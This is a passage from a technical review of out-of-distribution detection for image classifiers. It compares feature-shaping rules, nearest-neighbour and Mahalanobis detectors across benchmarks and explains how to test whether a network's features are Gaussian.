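ReAct and VRA are special cases of PLF. Setting $y_0=0$, $y_1=y_2=z_1$, $m_1=1$ and $m_2=0$ gives ReAct, and changing $y_1$ to 0 gives VRA. A thorough search should therefore find a PLF that does at least as well as either on the tuning images, whatever distribution the OOD features follow.

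### Results by architecture

The table gives FPR95 averaged over the eight OOD datasets that Mondal and colleagues use with ImageNet-1K. "Energy" is the energy score without shaping.

| Detector | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 61.0% | 61.4% | 74.0% | 74.9% |
| ReAct | 42.3% | 54.2% | 73.8% | 76.2% |
| VRA-P | 38.0% | 50.0% | 98.4% | 99.6% |
| FS-OPT | 39.8% | 51.8% | 69.5% | 72.2% |
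| PLF | 35.8% | 47.0% | 67.7% | 66.7% |
| ASH-B | 36.0% | 43.6% | 94.9% | 93.7% |
| ASH-S | 34.7% | 43.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% |

VRA-P is the VRA function given above. Among the rules that shape one feature at a time, PLF has the lowest FPR95 on all four networks. ASH-S beats PLF on both convolutional networks, and ASH-B beats it on MobileNetV2, but both ASH methods are nearly useless on the ViTs. On ViT-B/16, FS-OPT has a higher FPR95 than PLF but also a slightly higher AUROC (82.7% against 81.1%).

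On CIFAR-100, PLF's lead over other element-wise rules is small, and whether it beats ASH depends on the network. With a DenseNet, PLF has an FPR95 of 64.2%, compared with 65.2% for FS-OPT and 52.4% for ASH-S. With a small fully connected network, PLF has an FPR95 of 78.3%, compared with 86.7% for the best ASH variant.

On the OpenOOD benchmark, PLF ranks among the top three detectors on all four ID datasets. The table shows AUROC averaged over the near-OOD and far-OOD datasets.

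| ID data | Network | PLF | Best of the other detectors compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 91.4% | 92.2% (nearest neighbour) |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 80.6% | 82.0% (relative Mahalanobis) |
| ImageNet-200 | ResNet-18 | 89.6% | 90.1% (ASH) |
| ImageNet-1K | ResNet-50 | 89.0% | 88.7% (ASH) |

The winning detectors share few assumptions. The nearest-neighbour detector assumes no particular shape, while the relative Mahalanobis detector fits Gaussians to everything. On CIFAR-100, the energy score reaches 80.2% without shaping. PLF adds less than half a point, which is well within PLF's reported standard deviation of 1.2.

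PLF's first place on ImageNet-1K also depends on which detectors are compared. Djurisic and colleagues list near-OOD and far-OOD results for LTS and for SCALE, a version of ASH-S that scales the features without removing any. Both detectors average about 90.4% or 90.5% over the same five datasets, above PLF's 89.0%. The comparison looks fair because the energy score and ReAct have identical results in the two papers.

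Mondal and colleagues also tested detectors on eight sets of images that mostly show known classes in altered form, such as corrupted, stylized or generated versions. PLF had an average AUROC of 71.2%. The best result, 71.7%, came from a method that adjusts the softmax temperature and leaves the features unchanged.

### Does good detection support the assumption?

Mondal and colleagues' own results suggest that PLF's improvement doesn't depend on whether the features fit its assumptions. They describe MobileNetV2's ID features as Laplacian, which contradicts PLF's assumption that ID features are Gaussian, yet PLF lowers FPR95 by 14 points compared with the energy score. ViT-L/16 doesn't fit the assumptions either, and the improvement is 8 points. On ViT-B/16, they consider both the ID and OOD features Gaussian, which their theory allows, but the improvement is only 6 points. ResNet-50 is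 the only model with both a claimed match and a large improvement, of 25 points.

They take PLF's good results on mismatched networks as a sign that it is robust, which may be right. But if PLF works whether or not the assumption holds, its success can't confirm the assumption. PLF is flexible, and tuning adapts it to whatever separates the sample OOD images from ID images, so its success mainly shows that the tuned function carries over from those samples to the test data. The transfer from noise images to real photographs is impressive, but it could happen just as easily if neither produced Laplacian features.

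One could test the theory itself by computing the optimal function for Gaussian OOD features and for Laplacian ones, fixing both before seeing any detection results, and comparing them on several networks. If each function did best on the networks whose measured distributions match it, the shape of the OOD distribution would be a credible explanation. The benchmark results don't provide this comparison because they cover only PLF.

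It is unclear how much a detector gains from knowing the OOD distribution. Xu and colleagues report nearly perfect detection when they compute their optimal function from the true densities, even if they estimate those densities from 1% of the data. Zhao and colleagues gained almost nothing on seven of eight datasets when they used real OOD data. The two methods optimize different objectives over different kinds of functions, so the value of a correct assumption about OOD data seems to depend on the rest of the detector.

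Implementation details can also affect results more than any difference in assumptions. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 26.5% for ReAct over six OOD datasets. Zhao and colleagues report 82.0% over the same six datasets plus two more. Even if ReAct had accepted every image in the two extra datasets, the average would have risen only to 45%. The rest of the gap must come from the checkpoint or the settings. Müller and Hein's results for ReAct on two ResNet-50 checkpoints varied just as widely.

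### Why VRA and ASH fail on ViT

VRA-P's AUROC is 35.7% on ViT-B/16 and 16.7% on ViT-L/16, far below chance, so its score ranks OOD images above ID images most of the time. Reversing the score on ViT-L/16 would give an AUROC of 83.3%, as good as FS-OPT's. A wrong assumption about the tails alone would be more likely to lose information than to reverse the ranking, so VRA-P's FPR95 of 98.4% on ViT-B/16 probably has a cause other than its heavy-tail assumption.

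The sign of the features is a better explanation. A ReLU network has no negative features, but in a ViT a large negative feature can be strong evidence for a class. For example, a feature of −2 with a class weight of −1 adds 2 to the logit. VRA sets every feature below its lower cut-off to zero, including all the negative ones. ASH does nearly the same, because it removes the lowest 60% or more of each vector, and about half of a ViT's features are negative.

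Zhao and colleagues tested the rules on several networks with negative features, including Swin transformers and MLP-Mixers, which use only fully connected layers. The table shows AUROC for three of these networks. BFAct is a smooth version of ReAct that shrinks large features of either sign.

| Rule | Negative features | ViT-B/16 | Swin-S | MLP-Mixer-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Kept | 76.9% | 85.1% | 77.2% |
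| BFAct | Kept, large ones shrunk | 80.2% | 85.6% | 67.9% |
| FS-OPT | Rescaled | 82.7% | 85.0% | 75.9% |
| VRA-P | Set to zero | 35.7% | 20.3% | 18.7% |
| ASH-P | Mostly set to zero | 21.2% | 21.8% | 35.9% |
| ASH-S | Mostly set to zero | 18.5% | 18.3% | 33.9% |

On all three networks, the rules that keep negative features work reasonably well, while those that remove them do worse than chance. On ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, which have no negative features, all six rules have AUROCs above 80%. Tail shape doesn't separate the successes from the failures in this way. VRA works on ResNet-50 but fails on ViT-B/16, although Mondal and colleagues see Gaussian ID features in both. It also works on MobileNetV2, where they see Laplacian features.

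But negative features can't be the whole explanation. On a ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, VRA-P had an FPR95 of 13.7%, close to the energy score's 12.4%. Zhao and colleagues set the cut-offs for that network at the 60th and 95th percentiles of its features, but used fixed values of 0.5 and 1.0 for every ImageNet network. Those values suit a ResNet-50, where they are the 65th and 90th percentiles. On a network whose features were Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 3, the same cut-offs would set 57% of the features to zero, clip 37% to 1, and leave only 6% unchanged. Fixed cut-offs may therefore explain part of VRA-P's failure on the ImageNet ViTs, but they can't explain ASH's, because ASH always uses percentages. ASH-P also worked on the CIFAR-10 ViT, with an AUROC of 95.3%. With only ten classes, the positive features alone may provide enough evidence.

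To help separate these causes, one could apply VRA to the absolute value of each feature, restore the sign afterwards, and set the cut-offs by percentile. If VRA then worked on the ImageNet ViTs, its earlier poor results would not be evidence about the features' tails.

In LTS, Djurisic and colleagues replace negative features with zero when they compute the scaling factor for ViT, Swin and MLP-Mixer, and they report that this improves detection. Without this change, the factor would make little sense on a ViT, because layer normalization makes the features sum to zero before the gain and offset. The logits still come from the full feature vector, so no evidence for a class is lost. Adding the factor to ReAct lowered FPR95 on ViT-B/16 from 65.0% to 57.6%, averaged over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. The factor is smaller when a few units dominate, so the improvement suggests that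 OOD images have more concentrated positive features than ID images even in a ViT, where Mondal and colleagues saw two Gaussians that differ only in variance.

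## Is it better to drop the assumption or to train features that meet it?

Neither approach is better in general. On most ImageNet networks, a nearest-neighbour detector, which assumes no particular distribution, does worse than the Mahalanobis detector, but it does far better on a few networks where the Mahalanobis detector fails. Networks trained to have more Gaussian features detect OOD images better on small datasets, but that training also pushes the classes apart, and that separation may explain the improvement.

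### Distance to the nearest neighbours

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) objects that the mixture of Gaussians behind the Mahalanobis detector is a strong assumption that may not hold. The detector it proposes divides every training feature vector by its length and stores the results. For a new image, it normalizes the features in the same way, sorts the stored vectors by their distance from the result, and uses the $k$-th smallest distance:

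$$s(h)=-\lVert z-z_{(k)}\rVert,\qquad z=\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}.$$

For example, the feature vector (3, 4) normalizes to (0.6, 0.8). If the stored vectors are (0.8, 0.6), (0, 1) and (1, 0), its distances to them are 0.28, 0.63 and 0.89, so with $k=2$ the score is −0.63.

*Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* (2023) describes thresholding the distance to the $k$-th nearest stored vector as dividing the feature space at a level of the ID density, without assuming a formula for that density. If $k$ of $n$ stored vectors lie within a radius $r$ of a point, the density there is roughly $k/n$ divided by the volume of a ball of radius $r$. For a fixed $k$, a smaller $r$ means a higher density, so a threshold on $r$ acts like a threshold on the density.

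The detector still assumes that distance between features is meaningful. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is $2-2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them, so an image's nearest neighbours are those whose features point in the most similar directions. This distance weights every unit equally, whereas the Mahalanobis detector gives more weight to directions in which ID features vary little.

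Euclidean and Mahalanobis distances can differ greatly in how sensitive they are to a shift. Suppose a class has 1024 uncorrelated units, 100 with variance 1 and 924 with variance 0.01, and an OOD image is shifted by one standard deviation in each of the 924 low-variance units. Before normalization, the squared Euclidean distance between two images of the class averages 218, with a standard deviation of 28, and the shift adds only 9. The squared Mahalanobis distance from the class mean averages 1024, with a standard deviation of 45, and the shift adds 924. Giving little weight to the low-variance units helps if they contain only noise, but if OOD images differ in those units, the nearest-neighbour detector will miss most of the evidence.

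*Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector* (Liu and Qin, 2024) lists two settings for a nearest-neighbour detector on ImageNet: $k=1000$ with all the training images, and $k=10$ with a random 1% of them. Both values of $k$ are about 0.08% of the stored vectors, so they should give similar radii. With a ResNet-50, the FPR95 was 54.0% for the full set and 54.3% for the sample. If the nearest 1,000 neighbours all come from one ImageNet class, they make up about 78% of its training images. In that case, the detector measures how far an image is from most of the class and can't pick up much of the class's finer shape.

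Storing the full set of 2048-unit features takes about 10.5 GB at four bytes per number, compared with 25 MB for the class means and shared covariance of the Mahalanobis detector. A direct search also needs about 2.6 billion multiplications per image, against roughly 6 million for the Mahalanobis distances. Yet the nearest-neighbour detector was faster in the timings that Liu and Qin take from the 2022 paper, at 10.3 milliseconds per image against 35.8 for the Mahalanobis detector, including the network itself. The implementation must be the reason. Lee and colleagues' original Mahalanobis detector also perturbed the input and combined several layers, which would slow it down.

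Liu and Qin's own detector stores no training features except their mean, $\mu_{\text{train}}$. For each class $c$ other than the predicted class $y$, it computes the distance from $h$ to the boundary where the two logits are equal, and divides by the distance from the training mean:

$$\frac{|(w_y-w_c)^\top h+b_y-b_c|}{\lVert w_y-w_c\rVert\,\lVert h-\mu_{\text{train}}\rVert}.$$

The score is the average over those classes, and a low score indicates an OOD image. On the same ResNet-50, its FPR95 was 51.2%. Computing the score requires no assumption about the shape of the feature distribution, but Liu and Qin's proofs of why it works assume that the classes are equally common and Gaussian, with the same spherical covariance.

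### Mixtures, flows and exponential families

Another option is to keep a density for each class but make it more flexible. A Gaussian mixture combines several Gaussians with different means, covariances and weights, so it can represent a class with several clusters or heavy tails. However, it requires choosing the number of components, and each component is fitted to fewer images. Splitting an ImageNet class equally among three components leaves about 430 images for each, far too few to estimate a full covariance matrix for 2048 units. According to Müller and Hein, mixtures have worked in small-scale settings with changes to training, but attempts to use them as post-hoc detectors at ImageNet scale have so far failed.

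A normalizing flow learns an invertible function $f$ that turns the features into a standard Gaussian vector. Its log-density is

$$\log p(h)=\log\mathcal N(f(h);0,I)+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right|,$$

where the last term corrects for how much $f$ stretches or compresses the space around $h$. A flow can fit almost any smooth shape, but it is a second model that has to be trained, and its result depends on its design. In the CIFAR-100 experiment by Ren and colleagues, replacing the Gaussians with one flow per class raised AUROC by only about a point.

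ConjNorm (2024) is less flexible than a flow. It models each class with a member of the exponential family,

$$p(h\mid c)=g(h)\exp\big(\eta_c^\top h-\psi(\eta_c)\big),$$

where $\eta_c$ is a parameter vector for the class and $\psi$ makes the density integrate to one. Gaussians with a fixed covariance belong to this family, and so do exponential distributions. Apart from a term that is the same for all classes, the log-density is minus a Bregman divergence, which generalizes the squared distance to the class mean:

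$$d_\varphi(h,\mu_c)=\varphi(h)-\varphi(\mu_c)-\nabla\varphi(\mu_c)^\top(h-\mu_c).$$

If $\varphi$ is half the squared length of a vector, this is half the squared Euclidean distance. ConjNorm builds $\varphi$ from a norm with an adjustable exponent, searches for a good exponent, and estimates the normalizing constant by random sampling.

By the earlier softmax argument, the classifier's weights don't determine the common factor $g(h)$, so choosing the norm amounts to choosing $g(h)$. This allows more density shapes than a Gaussian alone, but choosing a norm still means assuming a shape for the density.

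### Why a better density can rank images badly

Even a perfect estimate of the ID density can rank images badly, because the best rule also uses the OOD density, as noted for GEM. The ranking also depends on how we express the features. Suppose an ID unit has the exponential density $e^{-z}$. The value 0.1 has density 0.90 and the value 1 has density 0.37, so 0.1 looks more familiar. If we take logarithms first, as Luzi and colleagues did before fitting their mixtures, the density at the same two points becomes $ze^{-z}$. It is now 0.09 for 0.1 and 0.37 for 1, so the order reverses even though both densities are exactly right. Taking logarithms would not change a ratio of ID to OOD densities, because it multiplies both by the same factor at each point. This is one reason to subtract a background model, as the relative Mahalanobis distance does.

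High dimensions make the problem worse. Suppose 1% of the training images show objects on plain backgrounds, and their features form a cluster half as wide as the main one in each of 2048 directions. A perfectly fitted mixture gives a typical image from the small cluster, despite its low weight, a log-density about 1,415 higher than a typical image from the main one. An OOD image of a blank wall whose features fell in the small cluster would then get a higher density than almost any ordinary photograph. Hassan and colleagues cite a similar finding about deep generative models, which can assign high likelihoods to structurally simple OOD images.

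Flexible models can also assign too much density to regions with no training images. Maximum likelihood scores a model only on ID data, so moving 1% of its probability into an empty region lowers the average log-density by only about 0.01. A detector could therefore accept every OOD image in that region even though the model fits the ID data almost perfectly. The nearest-neighbour detector avoids this error because its score is the distance to stored vectors, which is always large for a point far from all of them. Like GEM, though, it accepts OOD images whose features fall among those of a known class.

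### Statistics from before the averaging

DAVIS, the method of Hassan and colleagues, changes the features and leaves the choice of detector open. Instead of using only the average $\mu$ of each channel over its positions, it uses either

$$\mu+\gamma\sigma\qquad\text{or}\qquad m,$$

where $\sigma$ is the channel's standard deviation over the positions, $m$ is its maximum and $\gamma$ is a constant. An existing detector then scores the new vector.

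In the earlier example, channel 17 had the same average as a channel equal to 0.9 everywhere. Their standard deviations are 1.9 and 0, so with $\gamma=1$ the two channels give 2.8 and 0.9, which the detector can distinguish. Their maxima also differ, at 4.9 and 0.9.

The gain was large for Swin-B, a transformer that also averages over positions. Over five far-OOD datasets, the nearest-neighbour detector's FPR95 fell from 69.1% to 37.2% with $\mu+\gamma\sigma$, but only to 66.7% with the maximum alone. The best of the other detectors in the comparison had 49.6%. Most of the improvement with $\mu+\gamma\sigma$ came from iNaturalist (68.0% to 16.0%), Textures and OpenImage-O. On Places, FPR95 was still 66.2%.

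For older convolutional networks such as ResNet-50, DAVIS worked better with SCALE, the ASH-S variant, than with nearest neighbours. On ResNet-50, adding DAVIS lowered SCALE's FPR95 on far-OOD data by a relative 8% or so. The corresponding reduction on near-OOD data was only 2.6%, measured against the best earlier method.

DAVIS still assumes that the detector can use the new features. For energy-based scores, it multiplies them by weights that the network learned for plain averages. It also needs the full activation maps, so it can't run on stored feature vectors, and it has no direct equivalent for a ViT that uses only the class token. Hassan and colleagues do not list the Mahalanobis detector among the baselines they reproduced. There is no reason to expect maxima and standard deviations to be Gaussian, so the Mahalanobis detector's results with DAVIS would show whether richer features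 help even when they fit its Gaussian assumption poorly.

### Nearest neighbours against Gaussians

Results on the OpenOOD benchmark favour nearest neighbours over the plain Mahalanobis detector. Mondal and colleagues report these AUROCs, averaged over the near-OOD and far-OOD datasets. The ImageNet-1K network is a ResNet-50 and the others are ResNet-18s.

| ID data | Nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
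|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.2% | 87.9% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.7% | 65.8% | 82.0% |
| ImageNet-200 | 89.3% | 70.5% | 86.2% |
| ImageNet-1K | 82.6% | 66.7% | 82.6% |

It is hard to blame the Gaussian assumption for the poor results in the third column, because the relative distance in the last column fits one more Gaussian and closes most or all of the gap. The relative distance and nearest neighbours tie on ImageNet-1K, but the relative distance is better on near-OOD data (77.0% against 71.1%) and nearest neighbours are better on far-OOD data (90.2% against 86.4%).

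Müller and Hein's comparison of 44 ImageNet models gives the opposite order. The table shows FPR95 averaged over the five OOD datasets that OpenOOD uses for ImageNet-1K.

| Network | Nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 44 models | 48.9% | 42.5% | 34.9% |
| ViT-B/16, augreg | 54.3% | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| ViT-L/16, augreg | 50.6% | 21.0% | 23.9% |
| SwinV2-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 40.0% | 41.6% | 26.7% |
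| ResNet-50, torchvision's second set of weights | 67.8% | 49.5% | 52.0% |
| ResNet-50, supervised contrastive training | 47.0% | 95.5% | 44.5% |

The plain Mahalanobis detector beats nearest neighbours on 35 of the 44 models. The two studies differ mainly in their networks. Müller and Hein's models are mostly recent transformers and convolutional networks, many of them pretrained on larger datasets, while OpenOOD uses one ResNet-50. The ranking can differ even between networks with the same architecture. On a ResNet-50 with 76.7% accuracy, Liu and Qin report an FPR95 of 87.4% for the Mahalanobis detector and 54.0% for nearest neighbours, though with a partly different set of OOD data. On Müller and Hein's torchvision ResNet-50, which has 80.9% accuracy, the Mahalanobis detector beats nearest neighbours by 18 points.

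The Gaussian assumption doesn't consistently help when it is correct and hurt when it is wrong. Some networks do fit that pattern. The augreg ViTs come closest to meeting the assumption, and dropping it roughly doubles their FPR95. On SwinV2-B, whose features depart strongly from it, detectors with and without the assumption perform almost equally well. But the Mahalanobis detector, which makes the assumption, is six points better than the alternative on ConvNeXtV2-B, whose covariance deviation is close to SwinV2-B's, and two points worse on the miil ViT, whose deviation is much smaller.

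Comparing nearest neighbours with Mahalanobis++ is fairer, because both normalize the features. Mahalanobis++ has a lower FPR95 on all 44 models, by 14 points on average. So the shared covariance is worth keeping even where the features are not Gaussian. By the earlier ranking argument, the Mahalanobis score is also right for many heavy-tailed classes with ellipsoidal contours. A nearest-neighbour detector drops both the Gaussian curve and the covariance. Running it on normalized features rescaled by the inverse covariance would separate the two effects.

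On CIFAR-100, nearest neighbours do better than the plain Mahalanobis detector but worse than Mahalanobis++. Over eight networks, Müller and Hein report an average FPR95 of 50.9% for nearest neighbours, 52.5% for the plain Mahalanobis detector and 44.1% for Mahalanobis++. However, a single OOD dataset can strongly affect such averages. On Liu and Qin's CIFAR-10 network, the Mahalanobis detector has a lower FPR95 than nearest neighbours on three of four datasets but a higher average (36.4% against 33.7%), because it accepts 86% of the Places images as in-distribution.

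### Training features to be Gaussian

Venkataramanan, Benbihi and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Latent Representations for Uncertainty Estimation using Mahalanobis Distance in Deep Classifiers*, train the network to fit the detector. They argue that a class often contains several visually distinct groups, such as different viewpoints of one object, and that nothing in ordinary training makes their features Gaussian. Their method, MAPLE, works as follows on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100:

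1. Train with the usual classification loss plus a triplet loss, which is positive unless an image's features are closer to those of another image of the same class than to those of an image of a different class, by at least a fixed margin.
2. Every ten epochs, find the classes in which the network misclassifies more than 30% of the validation images.
3. Split each of those classes into at most five clusters with X-Means, an algorithm that chooses the number of clusters by how well spherical Gaussians fit them.
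4. Treat each cluster as a class of its own, enlarge the last layer to match, and continue training.

After training, MAPLE keeps the directions that account for 95% of the variance and computes the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cluster mean. On CIFAR-10, training produced 12 clusters, and the detector kept 12 of 640 directions. On ImageNet, training produced 1,223 clusters, and the detector kept 66 directions.

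Venkataramanan and colleagues checked the fit by comparing the quantiles of the squared distances with those of the chi-squared distribution that Gaussian features would give. The mean absolute difference was 3.54 for a standard network and 1.40 for MAPLE on CIFAR-10 (61% lower), and 4.48 and 1.98 on CIFAR-100 (56% lower). On CIFAR-10, the chi-squared distribution has a mean of 12, so MAPLE's remaining error is about 12% of the typical squared distance. However, the check used training features, whereas a detector has to accept test images. It also covers only the distances, so it could miss departures from normality that don't change the distances' distribution.

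MAPLE also converts each distance into a p-value, the share of a Gaussian class that would lie farther from the mean than the image does. Venkataramanan and colleagues interpret this as the probability that the image belongs to the class. But if the fit were perfect, the p-values of real members of a class would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, averaging 0.5, even if the classifier was right almost every time. It is hard to see how such values could have the calibration error of 1.2% reported for CIFAR-10. The conversion doesn't affect AUROC, because it keeps the order of the distances.

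MAPLE improved detection without reducing classification accuracy. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as near-OOD data, its AUROC was 92.6%, compared with 89.3% for Lee and colleagues' detector and 89.7% for the relative Mahalanobis distance on networks without the special training. The next table breaks the method down by part, giving AUROC for a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10.

| Training and detector | SVHN as OOD data | CIFAR-100 as OOD data |
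|---|---|---|
| Standard training, all directions | 75.2% | 58.3% |
| Standard training, reduced directions | 85.5% | 81.3% |
| Clustering only, reduced directions | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Triplet loss only, reduced directions | 94.5% | 91.2% |
| Both (MAPLE) | 99.6% | 92.6% |

Clustering, the step meant to make the classes Gaussian, did not improve results on CIFAR-100, the harder dataset, when used on its own. Dropping directions, which needs no retraining, and the triplet loss produced nearly all of the gain there. When Venkataramanan and colleagues raised the misclassification threshold from 30% to 40%, clustering split no classes, and AUROC on CIFAR-100 was still 92.1%. That run should be equivalent to using the triplet loss alone, which scored 91.2% in the table, so a difference of a point may be due to chance.

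The triplet loss pulls each class together and pushes different classes apart, which would help a detector whatever shape the classes have. It might also make the classes more Gaussian, but the quantile check covers only the standard network and the full method. VMDLS, which directly trains the features of each class toward a spherical Gaussian, reached only 86.8% on CIFAR-100 in the same comparison. SNGP, which constrains the network to preserve distances between inputs and doesn't require Gaussian classes, reached 91.1%.

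*Learning to Shape In-distribution Feature Space for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Zhang et al., 2024) builds the assumption into the training objective. The network learns features that follow a mixture distribution chosen in advance, and the method approximates the normalizing constants during training. The detector then uses that same distribution. ID features match it only to the extent that training succeeds and generalizes to new images, and the method does not constrain where OOD features land.

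### What retraining rules out

Retraining gives up the main advantage of a post-hoc detector. Müller and Hein point out that the best results usually come from models pretrained on large datasets, some of which are not public. Mahalanobis++ achieved the lowest average FPR95 across their 44 models, 17.7%, on a large pretrained transformer. Reproducing that pretraining with a new loss would take far more compute than changing the detector.

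The evidence at ImageNet scale is also thin. Venkataramanan and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 300 epochs and tested it on ImageNet-O. MAPLE's AUROC was 63.7%, against 55.3% for a standard network and 62.5% for an ensemble of three networks. The reported spread over ten runs was about six points for MAPLE and five for the ensemble, so MAPLE's 1.2-point lead over the ensemble may be due to chance.

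Training can also help detectors that make no Gaussian assumption. Liu and Qin compare ordinary training with supervised contrastive training. The table shows average FPR95 over four OOD datasets. The Mahalanobis figures for contrastive training come from SSD+, which normalizes the features first.

| ID data | Training | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 36.4% | 33.7% |
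| CIFAR-10 | Contrastive | 18.5% | 12.2% |
| ImageNet-1K | Ordinary | 87.4% | 54.0% |
| ImageNet-1K | Contrastive | 63.2% | 38.5% |

Both detectors improved, and nearest neighbours stayed ahead. So people who can retrain their network can combine better features with a detector that doesn't assume a fixed distribution. The large gap on ImageNet may be specific to this network and these datasets, since Mahalanobis++ was slightly better than nearest neighbours on Müller and Hein's contrastively trained ResNet-50. One could test whether Gaussian features are what helps by training networks with and without MAPLE's clustering, keeping the triplet loss in both, and running both detectors on each. If clustering improved only the Mahalanobis detector, the better Gaussian fit would be the likely cause.

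## How can you check the features of your own model?

It's best to check the exact weights you plan to deploy, because measurements from another network with the same architecture may not apply to them. Gomes and colleagues cite Henriksson and colleagues (2021), who found that small changes in a network's parameters can make an OOD detector worse while barely affecting the network's accuracy. A retrained or compressed network therefore needs a new check.

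### Extract the features and subtract class means

You can start by recording the vector that enters the final linear layer, using the same image size, cropping and numerical precision as in deployment. Multiplying it by the layer's weights and adding the biases should reproduce the network's logits. If it doesn't, you have recorded the wrong vector, for example a ViT's class token before layer normalization.

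You can compute the class means and the shared covariance matrix from the training images. You can then split ID images that the network never saw in training into two halves, one for fitting curves and the other (the held-out images) for comparing the fits.

You can subtract the training mean of its true class from each vector. If classes are small, training means are better than means computed from the new images, which would shrink the variance by a tenth with ten images per class.

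If a unit's histogram has two humps before you subtract each class's mean and one afterwards, the unit's average differs between classes, which the Mahalanobis detector allows for. If two humps remain, this suggests that some classes consist of separate groups, such as the different viewpoints that Venkataramanan and colleagues describe. A single mean fits those classes poorly, which is a reason to consider a nearest-neighbour detector.

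### Compare real and simulated norms

For each class, you can sample from a Gaussian with the class's mean $\mu_c$ and the shared covariance $\Sigma$, drawing one vector for each of the class's training images. You can then compare the norms of these vectors with those of the real features, as Müller and Hein did for SwinV2-B.

Each class's average squared norm shows whether total variance differs between classes. For the real training features in class $c$, this average is exactly $\lVert\mu_c\rVert^2+\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_c)$, where $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_c)$ is the sum of the class's variances. For the simulated features, it is $\lVert\mu_c\rVert^2+\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$, apart from random error, where $\Sigma$ is the shared covariance. A clear difference between the two averages means the class has more or less total variance than the shared covariance implies.

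If the averages agree but the real norms vary more within the class, the features of its images probably differ in scale. Either result is a reason to try normalized features. If the real and simulated norms are similar, normalization has little to correct, as with the augreg ViT.

Norms mostly reflect the directions with the largest variance, so it helps to compare squared Mahalanobis distances too, which weight all directions equally. For Gaussian classes with $D$ units, these distances average $D$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2D}$.

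### Draw quantile plots in several directions

You can draw quantile plots of the centred features along several directions, as Müller and Hein did. Heavy tails bend the right end of the plot above the diagonal and the left end below it. At the 99.9th percentile, a Gaussian value is 3.09 standard deviations above the mean and a Laplacian value is 4.39.

Random directions can hide heavy tails in individual units. With 1,024 independent Laplacian units, the projection onto a typical random direction has a kurtosis of only 3.01, because it averages over so many units. A scale shared by all units doesn't average out. If the plot bends in random directions, a shared scale is a likely cause. If it bends only for single units, the tails affect the Mahalanobis detector much less. Plots of the directions with the largest and smallest variance are also useful.

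You can then redraw each plot after dividing each class's values by that class's training standard deviation in the same direction. If the curve straightens, unequal class variances caused the bend. If it stays bent, possible causes include differences in scale between images of the same class and units that are not Gaussian within a class.

### Compare class variances

Along each direction, you can divide each class's variance by the shared variance. Even if all classes were Gaussian with the same covariance, these ratios would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2/n}$ for $n$ images per class. That is 4% for 1,280 images and 20% for 50.

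Müller and Hein's deviation score summarizes the squared differences over all directions, and ranged from 0.05 to 0.26 in the networks they examined. If a class has $1+a$ times the shared variance in every direction, its score is $a^2$. Comparing the score with $(\mathrm{tr}(A)/D)^2$, where $A$ is the matrix of relative covariance errors defined earlier, shows how much of it comes from overall scale. Normalization can reduce differences in scale, but it doesn't reliably align classes that spread in different directions. For those, it's worth comparing nearest neighbours as well.

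### Measure the shape of each unit

Like kurtosis, the deviation ratio doesn't depend on a unit's width. It is the mean absolute deviation divided by the standard deviation:

$$r=\frac{\mathbb E|z-\mu|}{\sqrt{\mathbb E(z-\mu)^2}}.$$

For a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean absolute deviation is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, so the ratio $r$ of mean absolute deviation to standard deviation is $0.798$. For a Laplacian with scale $b$, the mean absolute deviation is $b$ and the standard deviation is $b\sqrt2$, so $r=0.707$.

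| Distribution | Kurtosis | Deviation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 3 | 0.798 |
| Laplacian | 6 | 0.707 |
| Half-Gaussian | 3.87 | 0.801 |
| Half-Laplacian | 9 | 0.736 |

Kurtosis is very sensitive to outliers. Among 5,000 Gaussian values, a single value 20 standard deviations from the mean raises the kurtosis from 3 to about 30 but lowers the deviation ratio only to 0.77. However, the ratio is nearly the same for a Gaussian and a half-Gaussian, so it can't detect asymmetry. Neither measure reveals the cause of a heavy tail, since mixing Gaussians with different variances also raises kurtosis.

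### Compare fits on held-out images

Fit both curves to each unit on the fitting half of the new images. The Gaussian needs the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The Laplacian needs the median $m$ and the mean absolute distance from it, $b$. Then compute the average log-likelihood of the held-out values under each curve:

$$\ell_G=-\log(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})-\frac{\overline{(z-\mu)^2}}{2\sigma^2},\qquad \ell_L=-\log(2b)-\frac{\overline{|z-m|}}{b}.$$

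The bars denote averages over the held-out values, and the curve with the higher result fits better.

If a unit is symmetric and both halves of the data have the same spread, then $\ell_L-\ell_G=-\log r-0.274$, so the Laplacian fits better when the deviation ratio $r$ is below 0.760. The Gaussian fits better by 0.048 per value on Gaussian data, and the Laplacian fits better by 0.072 per value on Laplacian data.

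You can judge the size of a difference against these two numbers. With 25,000 roughly Gaussian values, a difference of 0.005 is about three standard errors, so a statistically clear difference in fit may still be small. You can estimate the uncertainty of an average over many units by resampling whole images rather than single values, because values from the same image are not independent.

### Fit the exponent

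A unit may be neither Gaussian nor Laplacian. The generalized Gaussian includes both:

$$p(z)=\frac{\beta}{2\alpha\,\Gamma(1/\beta)}\exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{|z-\mu|}{\alpha}\right)^{\beta}\right].$$

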